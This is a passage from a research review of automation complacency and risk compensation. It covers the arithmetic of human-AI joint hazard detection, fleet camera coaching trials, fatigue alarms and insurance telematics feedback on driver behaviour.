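But pairs did better in Cymek's own experiments, which simulated mammogram reading. When the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspector searched for less time, but the pair still found more targets than a person working alone. Teams therefore offer some protection, especially if members reach their judgements separately, but two people rarely catch as much as two independent checks would.

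### When the pair is no better than the person alone

Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards get past both. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same figures for laboratory hazards to argue that even a mediocre AI can add a lot of safety.

The calculation assumes that people watch as carefully with the AI as without it. Let h be the share of hazards that the person misses alone, m the share that the AI misses, and c the share of the AI's misses that the person also misses. Assume that the person acts on every correct flag, that false alarms cost nothing and that all hazards matter equally. The pair then misses m × c, and it is no better than the person alone once m × c = h, or

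c = h / m.

In the example, this is 0.2 / 0.3, or about two thirds. The table shows what happens as the person watches less, with the offset measured against the expected fall from 20% to 6%.

| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Hazards missed by both | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 6% | 0% |
| 40% | 12% | 43% |
| 67% | 20% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 171% |

In the example, a person who stops watching altogether misses everything the AI misses, which is worse than having no AI. This can happen only because the AI misses more hazards than the person does. If it missed only 15% of hazards, the pair would do better than the person alone even if the person stopped watching. Weaker AIs are riskier because less inattention is enough to cancel their benefit. If an AI missed 44% of hazards, about as many as the weaker computer in the simulator experiment, the pair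 would lose its whole advantage once the person missed 46% of what the AI missed.

A large drop in attention can therefore do very little harm when the machine is good. The robot in the circuit-board study missed about 5% of all defects. On the five test defects, students who checked the robot's work missed 34%, about twice the 16% missed by students working alone. If those five were typical, the robot and the student would both miss about 1.8% of defects, compared with 16% for a student alone. The drop in attention would offset only about 6% of the safety gain from adding the robot.

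### When both miss the same hazards

Even with no complacency, a person and an AI usually have some misses in common because some hazards are hard for both. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is one example. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the share that both miss as

m × h + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the hazards that are hard for the person are also hard for the machine. Suppose half of all hazards are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their averages are still 20% and 30%, but now 9% of hazards get past both instead of 6%. The person misses 30% of what the AI misses, and a researcher expecting 20% could mistake this for complacency.

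Radpour expects human and AI errors to be largely unrelated, since software doesn't get tired, but recognises that they become related when people defer to the AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap for a different kind of work. They collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of people working unaided had a correlation of 0.41 with those of an AI model, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. At that correlation, about 13.5% of hazards would get past both the person and the AI in the example, and more than half of the expected benefit would disappear even if nobody watched less closely.

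Workers' errors overlapped more with the model's when they saw its suggestions. Shi and colleagues took the majority answer of three workers on each question. On questions that the model got wrong, unaided workers were right 36.7% of the time, while other workers who chose from a list of the model's suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time. The workers with suggestions did better on questions that the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5%, and would not have shown the pattern on its own. The comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the difference, and these workers were not professionals.

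People can also put too much weight on a machine's agreement with them. A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan, and whose software marks nothing, may count these as two separate pieces of evidence even though both come from the same scan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and shows mathematically how counting the shared evidence twice makes decisions worse.

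Improving an AI may therefore help most in the cases where people depend on it most. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for mammography, in which readers using software miss 18.9% of cancers. If the software missed a tenth as many of the easy cancers, which make up 90% of the total, readers would still miss 18.7% of all cancers, because they find most of the easy ones without a prompt. The same improvement on the difficult 10% would lower the figure to 17.1%.

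### Less practice at catching faults

As a machine improves, the people watching it get less practice at catching its mistakes. Suppose a driver meets one serious hazard each working day. If the camera misses 30% of hazards, the driver has to catch one without its help once or twice a week. If it misses 1%, this happens two or three times a year. The driver with the better camera is much safer on average but less prepared for the hazards it misses. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

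*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and warns that a supervisor can keep approving an agent's actions while paying little attention to the details. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising itself weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. In the simulator experiment, the constant group's incomplete recovery after the computer was switched off is consistent with this, but two hours is too short to show a lasting loss of skill.

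Better machines can still reduce total harm. If the share of hazards the machine misses falls from 30% to 10%, the share of those that the person also misses would have to triple before the pair missed as many hazards as before. But the remaining accidents will tend to be ones in which the person was in a poor position to help, and investigators may blame the person for a lapse that the job made likely.

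### Too many false alarms

Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, where people ignore correct warnings. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse". Disuse is hard to avoid when real hazards are rare. Suppose 5 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and software flags 90% of them but also 10% of healthy patients. It will correctly flag 4 or 5 patients and wrongly flag about 100, so only about one flag in 23 is right. A clinician who has dismissed twenty flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

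A person can ignore a machine's warnings and still rely on its silence. Alberdi and colleagues explain this with Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, taking no action when it doesn't. Their research found that software could increase mammogram readers' errors even when the readers said they distrusted it. A reader may dismiss a correct mark because the marks around it are obviously false. A reader may also wait to see whether the software marks a borderline case that they would once have sent for more tests.

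To include ignored warnings in the break-even calculation, let d be the share of correctly flagged hazards that the person still misses. The pair then misses

m × c + (1 − m) × d.

If the person in the earlier example ignores one correct flag in ten, total misses rise from 6% to 13%, even though they watch as carefully as before. The break-even value of c falls from 67% to 43%, so much less complacency is enough to cancel the remaining benefit.

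Making an AI less sensitive can therefore improve safety. Suppose its designers cut false alarms so far that the person acts on every correct flag, but the AI now misses 40% of hazards instead of 30%. If the person still catches 80% of the hazards the AI misses, the pair misses 8% of all hazards instead of 13%.

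## Does coaching in the cab make professional drivers safer?

Coaching usually reduces the risky driving that cameras record, especially when a manager takes part. It is much less certain that coaching prevents crashes. Most trials have counted video clips instead of crashes, and hardly any were designed to check whether coached drivers took more risk in other ways. The strongest trial also predates AI cameras. Its equipment saved a clip when it sensed a jolt, and trained reviewers then watched it to see what the driver had been doing.

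### Warning lights, with and without a supervisor

That trial came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) followed 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. One company delivered goods to convenience stores in box trucks, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas sites in pickups.

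Each vehicle had one camera facing the road, another facing the driver, and a small light near the mirror. The light stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving. It made no sound, and supervisors received no record of the flashes. Drivers in the coaching condition had the light and also met privately with a supervisor, who played clips of their riskiest driving and went over safer habits. Of the drivers who should have had a session, 88% had at least one.

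The researchers divided 20 sites into three groups. After a baseline period, one group had the lights alone and then the lights with coaching, a second had these conditions in the reverse order, and a third had neither lights nor coaching. Reviewers scored each clip from 0 to 4. A clip could score 3 or 4 for one serious fault, such as texting, or for several lesser ones. The main outcome was the share of clips with those scores.

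| Period | Serious clips, groups with feedback | Serious clips, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights alone, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% (both feedback periods) |
| Coaching plus lights | 6.0% | 9.8% (both feedback periods) |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

Drivers improved with the lights alone, but so did the control group. Bell and colleagues used an odds ratio to compare drivers who got feedback with the control group. A ratio of 1 means the odds of a serious clip changed equally in both groups, and a lower ratio means the drivers with feedback improved more. The ratio was 0.86 for the lights alone and 0.52 for coaching plus lights. Only the result for coaching plus lights was statistically significant.

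The benefit of coaching may be smaller than the published ratio of 0.52 suggests. The counts behind the table give a ratio of about 0.72, and 0.52 is almost exactly the square of that. This would happen if the analysis had added the results of the two coached groups instead of averaging them. Correcting such an error would not change which results were significant, but it would bring the estimated benefit of coaching much closer to that of the lights.

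When drivers had only the lights, the odds ratio for a serious clip was 0.86, with a margin of error from 0.51 to 1.43, so the lights could have halved the odds or raised them by about 40%. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a summary for employers, therefore overstates the finding when it states that risky driving did not decline with the lights alone.

The lights were also a weak form of automated feedback. They reacted only to the vehicle's movement, so a driver who texted without a seat belt at a steady speed saw a green light. Missing seat belts, phones and other distractions made up nearly half of the faults in the serious clips. The NIOSH trial had no feedback that identified these faults as they happened, as an AI camera does when it alerts the driver to put the phone down.

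A supervisor explains what went wrong, but also makes drivers aware that someone is watching. The trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being watched. Serious clips stayed rare for about three months after the lights and coaching stopped, which suggests that drivers were not merely reacting to prompts. However, the cameras were still running, and every site, including the control sites, still posted a weekly graph of its drivers' safe miles.

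The results for seat belts were slightly different. During coaching, the share of clips showing someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% in the coached group and rose from 31% to 40% in the control group. After coaching ended, the share rose only slightly in the coached group, to 15%, but fell to 25% in the control group, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

### Drivers who learn to "drive softer"

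Counting clips can make drivers look safer than they are. The company that supplied the NIOSH cameras knew that drivers learn to "drive softer", braking and turning gently enough to avoid setting off the camera. Suppose a driver holds a phone a tenth of the time, and harsh manoeuvres trigger 40 clips a month. About four will show the phone. If the driver then brakes more gently and triggers only 20 clips, about two will show it, even though the driver holds the phone as much as before.

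The supplier usually made the triggers more sensitive as driving became softer. This gave managers enough clips to discuss, but a clip in June might record a milder jolt than one in January. For the trial, Bell and colleagues had the supplier add a second set of triggers, more sensitive than usual, and leave them unchanged throughout. Each day, the system picked one of the resulting clips at random for each vehicle. The researchers compared the share of these clips that showed risky driving, rather than the number. In the example, that share is 10% in both months, so softer braking doesn't make phone use appear to improve.

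The camera records a clip only when a jolt triggers it, so a driver who uses a phone only on smooth, empty roads will still rarely appear in the sample. The researchers also had to discard 16% of the clips because the camera's view was obstructed and they couldn't tell what the drivers were doing.

Drivers can fool simpler sensors more directly. Bell and colleagues mention an earlier study of ambulance crews in vehicles with seat-belt sensors, where the researchers acknowledged that some drivers may have buckled the seat belt behind their backs.

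Cameras that recognise a phone in the image don't need a jolt to trigger them, so drivers should find it harder to avoid detection by braking gently. But the cameras' counts still depend on settings and software. If an update improves phone detection, drivers will seem to use their phones more even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Anyone comparing scores over time, whether a fleet manager or an insurer with a driving app, needs to know whether the detector has changed.

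### Fleet trials without a control group

Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested warning lights and coaching for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the American truck-safety regulator. They recorded truck drivers at two carriers for four weeks without feedback, then for thirteen weeks with the lights and coaching. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) reports that risky events fell by 38% at the first carrier, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52% at the second, from 4.0 to 1.9.

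Neither carrier had a control group, and the outcome was the number of clips recorded by a fixed trigger, so softer driving alone could account for some of the fall. Drivers at the second carrier also resisted by blocking the camera that filmed them. Reviewers found it blocked in 2 events during the first four weeks and in 276 during the next thirteen, more than twice the number of valid clips from that period. Clips of unbelted drivers fell by more than 80% per mile, but part of that fall may be due to blocked cameras, which kept reviewers from seeing whether drivers wore belts.

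Managers at the second carrier logged 37 coaching sessions, against 32 at the first, but they seem to have rarely followed the recommended procedure. Of the fourteen drivers who returned a questionnaire after a session, only one had watched the video, and managers usually gave feedback by sending everyone a message, such as a reminder to wear seat belts. If some of the improvement was real, knowing that a manager could see the clips may have influenced drivers more than any lesson drawn from them. That would fit the NIOSH result, since no supervisor saw what the lights had flagged.

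A larger Virginia Tech study covered 354 drivers in seven fleets. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), researchers recorded a month of ordinary driving, then nine months with monitoring and coaching, then two months without the system. High-severity events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another while the system was on. Coaching worked better when it came within a week of the event than when it was sporadic.

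The reported reductions were larger after coaching stopped, at 73% and 69%. Lasting habits could explain why events stayed rare, but they don't readily explain why the second fleet improved so much more once coaching ended. Changes in season, routes or staff might explain it, but the article mentions no control group that would reveal them. The article also gives figures for only two of the seven fleets.

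### Live warnings and scores in Europe

The European project i-DREAMS introduced live warnings and after-trip feedback one at a time, which helps to show what each adds. *The effectiveness of real-time and post-trip interventions* (Song, Brijs and colleagues, 2025) reported on 100 ordinary car drivers, half Belgian and half British, who used the system for 18 weeks. For the first four weeks, the system only recorded their driving. Then a small display began to warn of tailgating and speeding, with thresholds that varied with conditions such as the weather and the driver's fatigue. Four weeks later, drivers also got an app that scored each trip. For the last six weeks, the app added goals, badges and a public leaderboard.

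Tailgating and speeding fell in both countries when the live warnings began. Adding scores made no significant difference. The game elements reduced harsh braking, acceleration and cornering among Belgian drivers, who had more room to improve, but not significantly among British drivers.

In the i-DREAMS study, automated warnings seemed to work without a manager, unlike the lights in the NIOSH trial. The i-DREAMS display showed the driver the fault and kept warning until the driver corrected it, and the researchers measured the same behaviours that it warned about. These differences may be enough to explain the better result. But the study had no control group, every driver went through the phases in the same order, and pandemic restrictions were changing the traffic at the time. Some of the researchers had also helped design the system.

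Results for professional drivers were less encouraging. *Effects of i-DREAMS interventions on the driving behaviour among Belgian truck drivers* (Hagos, 2022) analysed data from 21 drivers who covered about 692,000 km over the same four phases. The total number of risky events did not change significantly. Average rates of speeding and harsh acceleration were lower in every phase with feedback, so there may have been a real improvement that was too small to detect with 21 drivers. Professionals may also have less to correct. Hickman and Hanowski note that novice teenage drivers in an earlier trial had about ten times as many risky events per mile as the truckers in their own trial.

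### What users of AI cameras report

Few independent trials have tested current AI cameras in working fleets, and most of the recent figures come from suppliers and their customers. Transport Topics reports that Dohrn Transfer, an American carrier using Samsara cameras, had 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

This figure is at least based on accidents, but it is weak evidence of the cameras' effect. The carrier had installed them more than a year before the article appeared, so drivers may already have been using them during part of the earlier quarter. The figure is also not adjusted for miles driven or weather. If accidents fell from, say, 100 to 85, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

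An insurance broker at Marsh Risk, which sells a product developed with Samsara, told Transport Topics that the evidence is clearer for alerts and driver assistance than for coaching. He said the effect of coaching on rare catastrophic events is less well documented.

### Crashes and compensation

None of the controlled evidence shows fewer crashes. Bell and colleagues left collisions out of their analysis because the camera supplier, worried about liability, would not score them. Hickman and Hanowski recorded three collisions before coaching and four during it, over roughly four times the distance. The rate was lower during coaching, but seven collisions are far too few to judge by. Bell and colleagues also describe a pilot with 37 commercial vehicles in which crash costs fell by 86% over the three years after coaching began. The pilot had no control group either, and in so small a fleet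 one expensive crash can make up most of the total.

A convincing trial would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in crashes, researchers would need about 350 crashes among uncoached drivers and 280 among coached ones. If there is one crash a year for every five trucks, each group would need roughly 1,800 trucks for a year. A big fleet could run a trial this size, but a university with a hundred borrowed trucks could not, so researchers count harsh braking instead. NIOSH still lists which recorded measures correlate with crashes as a question for further research.

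The same trials offer a few clues about risk compensation, although none was designed to test for it. The most suggestive comes from the second FMCSA carrier, where clips of drivers following too closely rose from 5 in the first four weeks to 44 in the next thirteen. That is an increase from about 3 to 7 per 100,000 miles, while clips as a whole became much rarer. Blocked cameras can't explain the increase, because the other lens still showed the road.

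Drivers who felt safer with the system, or who were concentrating on seat belts because their manager kept mentioning them, might have followed other vehicles more closely. But five clips are too few for a reliable baseline, and a handful of drivers could have produced most of the rise. At the first carrier, where managers coached properly, the rate stayed at about 7 per 100,000 miles.

In the i-DREAMS data, tailgating fell and stayed lower for the remaining 14 weeks. It should have increased if drivers had relied on the display to tell them when to back off. Harsh braking and cornering, which the display didn't warn about, did not increase. Song and colleagues also cite a British road experiment in which drivers with a live driving aid left gaps 14% longer on average.

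This is reasonable evidence that drivers don't follow other vehicles more closely when a device warns them every time they do. It doesn't show whether they take more of the risks the device doesn't warn about, such as setting out in worse weather or looking at the road less.

### Do drivers rest when a fatigue alarm sounds?

A driver who hears a fatigue alarm can stop and sleep, or carry on and rely on the next alarm to wake them. One such alarm measured how much of the time a driver's eyes were closed. NHTSA said its purpose was to alert drivers and motivate them to seek rest.

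In 1998 Vincent, Noy and Laing reported a closed-track experiment on whether a fatigue alarm changes when drivers rest. Thirty-two drivers completed two long overnight drives a week apart, and half of them had a working alarm on the second drive. All of them could take breaks whenever and for as long as they wanted. The alarm made no difference to how long they drove, how many breaks they took, how long the breaks lasted or how tired they became.

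The drivers therefore showed no sign of either compensation or benefit. Only 16 people used the alarm, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction. It also took place on a test track, where drivers had no deliveries to make. Half-hour breaks did little to relieve drowsiness, so a driver who obeys the alarm and stops to rest may be nearly as dangerous afterwards.

Later studies put eyelid-tracking cameras in working trucks. Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, observed 49 trucks at three South African long-haul companies for five months. Microsleeps and long eyelid closures, verified by staff at a monitoring centre, became less frequent with live feedback.

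The largest figures come from Seeing Machines, whose camera system alerts drivers with an alarm and vibration while analysts contact their managers. Its *World-Leading Driver Fatigue and Distraction Technology* reports that fatigue events fell by about 66% with the alarm alone and by over 90% when managers responded in real time. Its *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) bases its case for involving managers on a 2017 study by Michael Fitzharris and colleagues. In that study, an Australian fleet first recorded drivers without feedback, then turned on the alarms, and then added calls to managers. As with the NIOSH supervisors, involving a manager seems to add a good deal to the effect of the alarm.

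But drivers can have fewer eyelid closures without being better rested. A driver who pulls over and sleeps will have fewer, but so will one whom the alarm startles into keeping their eyes open for the rest of the shift. The second driver is still tired and may react slowly even with their eyes open.

Extra hours of drowsy driving can cancel an alarm's safety benefit. Suppose an alarm prevents 40% of the crashes that would happen in each hour of drowsy driving. If drivers who trust it spend 25% more hours driving drowsy, their crashes during those hours fall to 0.6 × 1.25 = 75% of the original number. The reduction is 25% instead of 40%, so the extra hours cancel about 38% of the benefit. If drivers spend two thirds more hours driving drowsy, they cancel all of it.

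Researchers know much more about detecting fatigue than about what drivers do after it is detected. *The i-DREAMS intervention strategies to reduce driver fatigue and sleepiness* notes that the field has paid less attention to how systems should intervene once they detect a tired driver. Samsara's AI voice agent, which phones drowsy drivers, is an attempt to fill this gap, but Transport Topics gives no figure for how many drivers pull over when they get the call.

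Employers, as well as drivers, may decide how much risk to take when a cab has a fatigue alarm. Companies and drivers interviewed for *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a study for Australia's heavy-vehicle regulator (NHVR), wanted more flexible rules on rest breaks and shifts for firms that use the technology well. Such rules could allow employers to schedule longer work because they rely on the alarm.

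Fleets with these cameras could answer much of the question from their own records, which already show when each alarm sounds and when the truck next stops. If drivers take longer to stop after an alarm as the months pass after installation, or drive more hours at night, they are probably relying on the alarm so they can keep driving.

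## Can feedback on a good score make a driver less careful?

Coaching usually points out drivers' mistakes, but a score can also show them that they are doing well. A driver who sees 92 out of 100 may decide they can be less careful. The closest evidence comes from insurance apps, which use a phone's sensors to score how people drive. Checking such a score seems to make people drive worse briefly. Yet programmes that send drivers regular feedback and pay them for driving well make their driving safer overall. The scores resemble those from fleet cameras, but the studies mostly concern people driving their own cars, and few tested messages written by AI.

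### Drivers who checked their scores

In *Does Immediate Feedback Make You Not Try as Hard?*, Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine (2021) analysed records from an app that measured harsh braking, speeding and steep acceleration. Drivers could open a detailed report soon after a trip. Those who opened it then drove about 14.9% worse, on average, than those who didn't. The researchers calculate that this would shorten the time between accidents by 6.9%, or about a year, which implies a typical driver has an accident every fourteen or fifteen years. *When Feedback Backfires*, an article from the Foster School of Business at Shunko's university, puts the decline at 13% and adds that it was short-lived.

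Drivers decided for themselves whether to check their scores, so a simple comparison between checking and not checking would be misleading. Careful drivers may check their scores more often, which would make checking seem helpful. Other drivers may check mainly after a bad trip, and their next trip would probably be better anyway, because a more ordinary trip usually follows an unusually bad one.

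To get around this, the researchers used instrumental-variable regression. This method needs an instrument, meaning something that changes whether drivers look but has no other connection with how they drive. Suppose an app sends reminders after randomly chosen trips. Drivers open the report after 60% of trips with a reminder and 40% of trips without one, and their next score is on average one point lower after a reminder. If reminders matter only because they make people look, the effect of looking is

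1 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 5 points.

The estimate is only as reliable as the instrument. If the reminders in this example also distracted drivers, the calculation would wrongly attribute that harm to the report. The estimate also covers only drivers who look at the report because of a reminder, not those who would always or never look. The 14.9% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt suppliers' claims that immediate feedback improves driving, but it is weaker evidence of harm than a randomised trial would give.

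A supplier's study that made no such correction reached the opposite conclusion. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which makes driving apps for insurers, followed 100,000 American drivers for three months. *Study: The Importance of Engagement in Safe Driving Programs* reports that the riskiest drivers who used the app most reduced their speeding by 27% and their distracted driving by 20%. But only 12% of drivers opened the app more than 20 times in four weeks, according to Carrier Management (2024), and those drivers may already have decided to drive better. In Swift (2026), *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour*, senior British underwriters disagree about how much difference these programmes make.

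Choudhary and colleagues found two exceptions to the decline. Feedback helped in the short term when it showed a very large drop in performance, which happened in only 3% of cases. It also helped drivers who were just below the score needed for an insurance reward, and they tried harder after looking at it.

### Trials that paid for safer driving

*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,449 American drivers, found that feedback and money together improved driving. The researchers first recorded everyone for six weeks without feedback. For the next twelve weeks, a control group continued as before, while three other groups got weekly text messages and could earn up to $100 depending on how safely they drove overall.

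One of these groups got standard feedback on speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. The researchers gave each driver in the second group one low-scoring behaviour to work on each week, with a modest goal. Drivers in the third group chose their own behaviour and goal. Compared with the control group, the three groups reduced speeding by 11 to 13%, hard braking by 16 to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25%. Focusing on one behaviour at a time made no significant difference.

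The app also monitored the control group, so being watched can't explain these improvements. But everyone who got feedback could also earn money, and the money may have mattered more than the feedback. AAA Oregon/Idaho's *Good feedback makes better drivers* reports that more than two-thirds of participants found the chance to earn money very motivating, while nearly 54% said they benefited from the weekly feedback.

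In an earlier 28-week trial, *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (Stevenson et al., 2021) compared feedback alone, feedback with money and no feedback. Feedback with money improved a composite measure of safe driving, and Ebert and colleagues cite the trial as evidence for combining the two. The combination did not significantly improve speeding, hard braking or rapid acceleration taken separately, possibly because the trial was small.

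Handheld phone use did not fall in the trial of 1,449 drivers, possibly because the scoring was generous. According to ScienceBlog, Ebert explained that a driver could get an "A" while handling the phone 6% of the time, or nearly four minutes in every hour. Drivers who get that grade have no reason to think they should change. The researchers assigned low-scoring behaviours, so they would not have assigned phone use to these drivers. Insurers have a reason to score generously, since strict scores could discourage people from signing up.

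Drivers do use their phones less when a programme targets phone use. Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, a seven-week trial with customers already in an American insurer's app programme. They assigned customers to a control group or to one of five programmes. One sent customers a weekly notification comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers, and others offered money. Ebert and colleagues report that feedback and incentives significantly reduced handheld use, and that the successful programmes paid people each week for meeting manageable goals.

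In the trial of 1,449 drivers, the improvements lasted for the six weeks after the messages and payments ended. If drivers had been careful only for the money, they should have slipped back during those weeks. The app was still recording them, though, and that may have helped. Ebert and colleagues also describe a large study by Jin and Vasserman of insurance customers whose monitoring stopped. Those customers' crash claims rose afterwards, but they still made fewer claims than people who had never joined the monitoring program.

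### Slack, licence and self-confidence

A reward that starts at a fixed score lets drivers above it lose some points without losing money. Suppose an insurer pays $100 to anyone who scores at least 80. A driver on 79 can earn $100 by gaining one point, while a driver on 88 can lose eight points and still collect the money. If the insurer paid $1 per point instead, both drivers would lose a dollar for every point they dropped. Choudhary and colleagues recommend such continuous rewards, although the driver on 79 would then have much less reason to improve.

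Averaging can also let a driver become less careful with little effect on the score. Ebert and colleagues sent the standard-feedback group a running average each week, according to a copy of the trial's registration on BiotechHunter. If each week counts equally, a driver who averages 90 for eleven weeks and then scores 78 in the twelfth still has an average of 89. Late in the programme, a driver would have to drive much worse to change the score noticeably, and has less reason to try.

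People may also become less careful when they have no reward to protect. In self-licensing, someone who has behaved well feels entitled to a lapse, as when a dieter eats cake after a week of salads. A good score could also make drivers overestimate their skill. Shunko says in the Foster School of Business article that positive feedback reinforces an "optimism bias" and can lead to riskier behaviour. Of the three explanations, overconfidence is the closest to risk compensation.

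These explanations predict different patterns. If slack is the cause, drivers should become less careful only after they pass the threshold, and a continuous reward should remove the slack. Self-licensing could follow any score the driver considers good, even one too low to earn the reward. If overconfidence is the cause, showing drivers how they compare with better drivers should help. The extra effort just below the threshold shows that rewards matter, but it doesn't rule out self-licensing or overconfidence.

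### Comparing drivers with their own past

Whether a score seems good depends on what the driver compares it with, which psychologists call a reference point. In *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2019) tested three reference points in a randomised experiment with 1,069 drivers in India. After a trip, an app compared the driver's score with their personal best, their personal average or their previous score. Its messages urged drivers who had fallen short to beat that figure, and those who had beaten it to keep improving. A control group got no such messages.

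Comparisons with the personal best and the personal average improved scores by 18.17% and 18.71% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary from trip to trip. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a trip from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The app company estimated that this would add nearly 1.8 years to the time between accidents. Comparing drivers with their previous score had no detectable effect, perhaps because a driver can beat the score from a bad trip without taking any more care than usual.

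The most effective message differed between drivers. Good drivers who seldom checked their feedback gained most from comparison with their personal best, while poor drivers who checked often gained most from comparison with their average. A good driver aiming for a personal best has little room to ease off, but a poor driver's personal best may be so far above their usual score that it seems out of reach. The researchers estimated that matching messages to drivers could increase the benefit by about 11%.

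Comparisons with other people can backfire for people who already do well. The nudge paper cites a 2007 study in which households received messages about social norms meant to reduce their electricity use, and those that already used little then used more. A safe driver who learns that most others brake harder might relax in the same way. But the paper also cites an experiment in which text messages comparing drivers with others reduced traffic violations by 5 to 6%, so the messages either did not backfire there or did so too rarely to cancel the benefit.

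Praise for a particular action may be safer than praise for a total score. Orsini, De Cet and colleagues tested both praise and criticism in a driving simulator in *Real-time coaching programs for Manage-How-You-Drive insurance schemes*. Some drivers got a pleasant sound or a white light when they braked or accelerated smoothly, while others got a buzzer or a purple light when they did so harshly. The 74 drivers who finished the experiment drove three times at four-week intervals, first without feedback, then with it, and then after it was removed.

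Praise worked about as well as criticism. Among drivers who started out aggressive, harsh events fell from 8.4 per drive to 4.2 with feedback, and were at 4.0 after it ended. Some of this fall may be due to chance, since the researchers classified drivers by their first drive and had no group without feedback. The more careful drivers slowed down slightly with feedback, from 53.7 to 51.3 km/h, then returned to their original speed when it ended. The share of their following time spent too close to the vehicle in front rose from 22% to 26% with feedback, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

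### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different effects. Choudhary and colleagues compared drivers with the app who looked at a report with drivers with the app who did not. Ebert and colleagues compared an entire programme, including money, with no programme.

| Study | Who got the feedback | Reward | What the researchers followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues, 2021 | Drivers who chose to open a report | Insurance reward with thresholds | Driving after looking | 14.9% worse |
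| Ebert and colleagues | Everyone in three of four groups | Up to $100 for overall safety | 12 weeks, then 6 without feedback | Safer, except for phone use |
| Stevenson and colleagues | Everyone in two of three groups | Money in one group | 28 weeks | Better overall with feedback and money |
| Delgado and colleagues | Insurance customers assigned to it | Varied by group | 7 weeks | Less handheld phone use |
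| Choudhary and colleagues, nudges | Everyone in three of four groups | None for following the message | Trip scores | Better with two of three messages |

Both main results could therefore be true. Suppose a programme reduces a driver's harsh events from 10 to 8 per 100 miles, but checking a good score raises the rate to 9 on the next trip. The programme still makes that trip safer, but checking the score offsets half the benefit. An average improvement over twelve weeks could include many such lapses, especially among drivers whose scores were already high.

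Timing may also matter, because a score for one trip depends heavily on traffic and luck. A driver who responds to each score will often relax or worry for no good reason. Weekly feedback averages out some of that variation. A text message also reaches everyone in the group, including drivers who would never open a report, whereas the 2021 study could measure a report's effect only on people who might read it.

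### Coaching messages written by AI

AI can now write a different message for each driver, but there is little evidence yet on whether this works better than a score. Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm* describes a six-month trial with 5,000 insurance customers. Some got short messages written by generative AI about their recent driving, and the others got standard feedback. The trial recorded changes in driving as well as personality and "driving mindfulness". Kinnear's summary, for a British road-safety conference, gives no results.

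Kinnear's consultancy, Affective Mobility, also took part in research behind an AI coach that the South African insurer Discovery Insure launched in January 2026. The coach picks a habit for each client to work on and sets a short-term goal, which the client can meet to earn points worth money. The coach also gives a spoken alert as clients approach a stretch of road where they often brake or corner harshly, according to Discovery Insure's *Introducing Advanced Driving Instructor* (2026).

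In *Discovery uses AI to reduce risky driving*, Malinga (2026) reports that, according to the insurer, clients with goals had reduced risky events by 3 to 10% by November. Of those who met a goal, 68% kept up the improvement the following month, so about a third did not. These figures have no control group for comparison, and the way the coach chooses goals could inflate them. If a driver who averages ten harsh-braking events a month happens to have fourteen in one month, the coach may choose braking as the next goal. A return to ten would then look like a 29% improvement even if the driver had ignored every message.

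Discovery also reports that clients who meet one goal are 2.6 times more likely to meet the next. This doesn't show that self-licensing, or relaxing after a success, is rare, because conscientious people are more likely to meet every goal. The figure could be this high even if success made each client a little less careful.

### From private motorists to people driving for work

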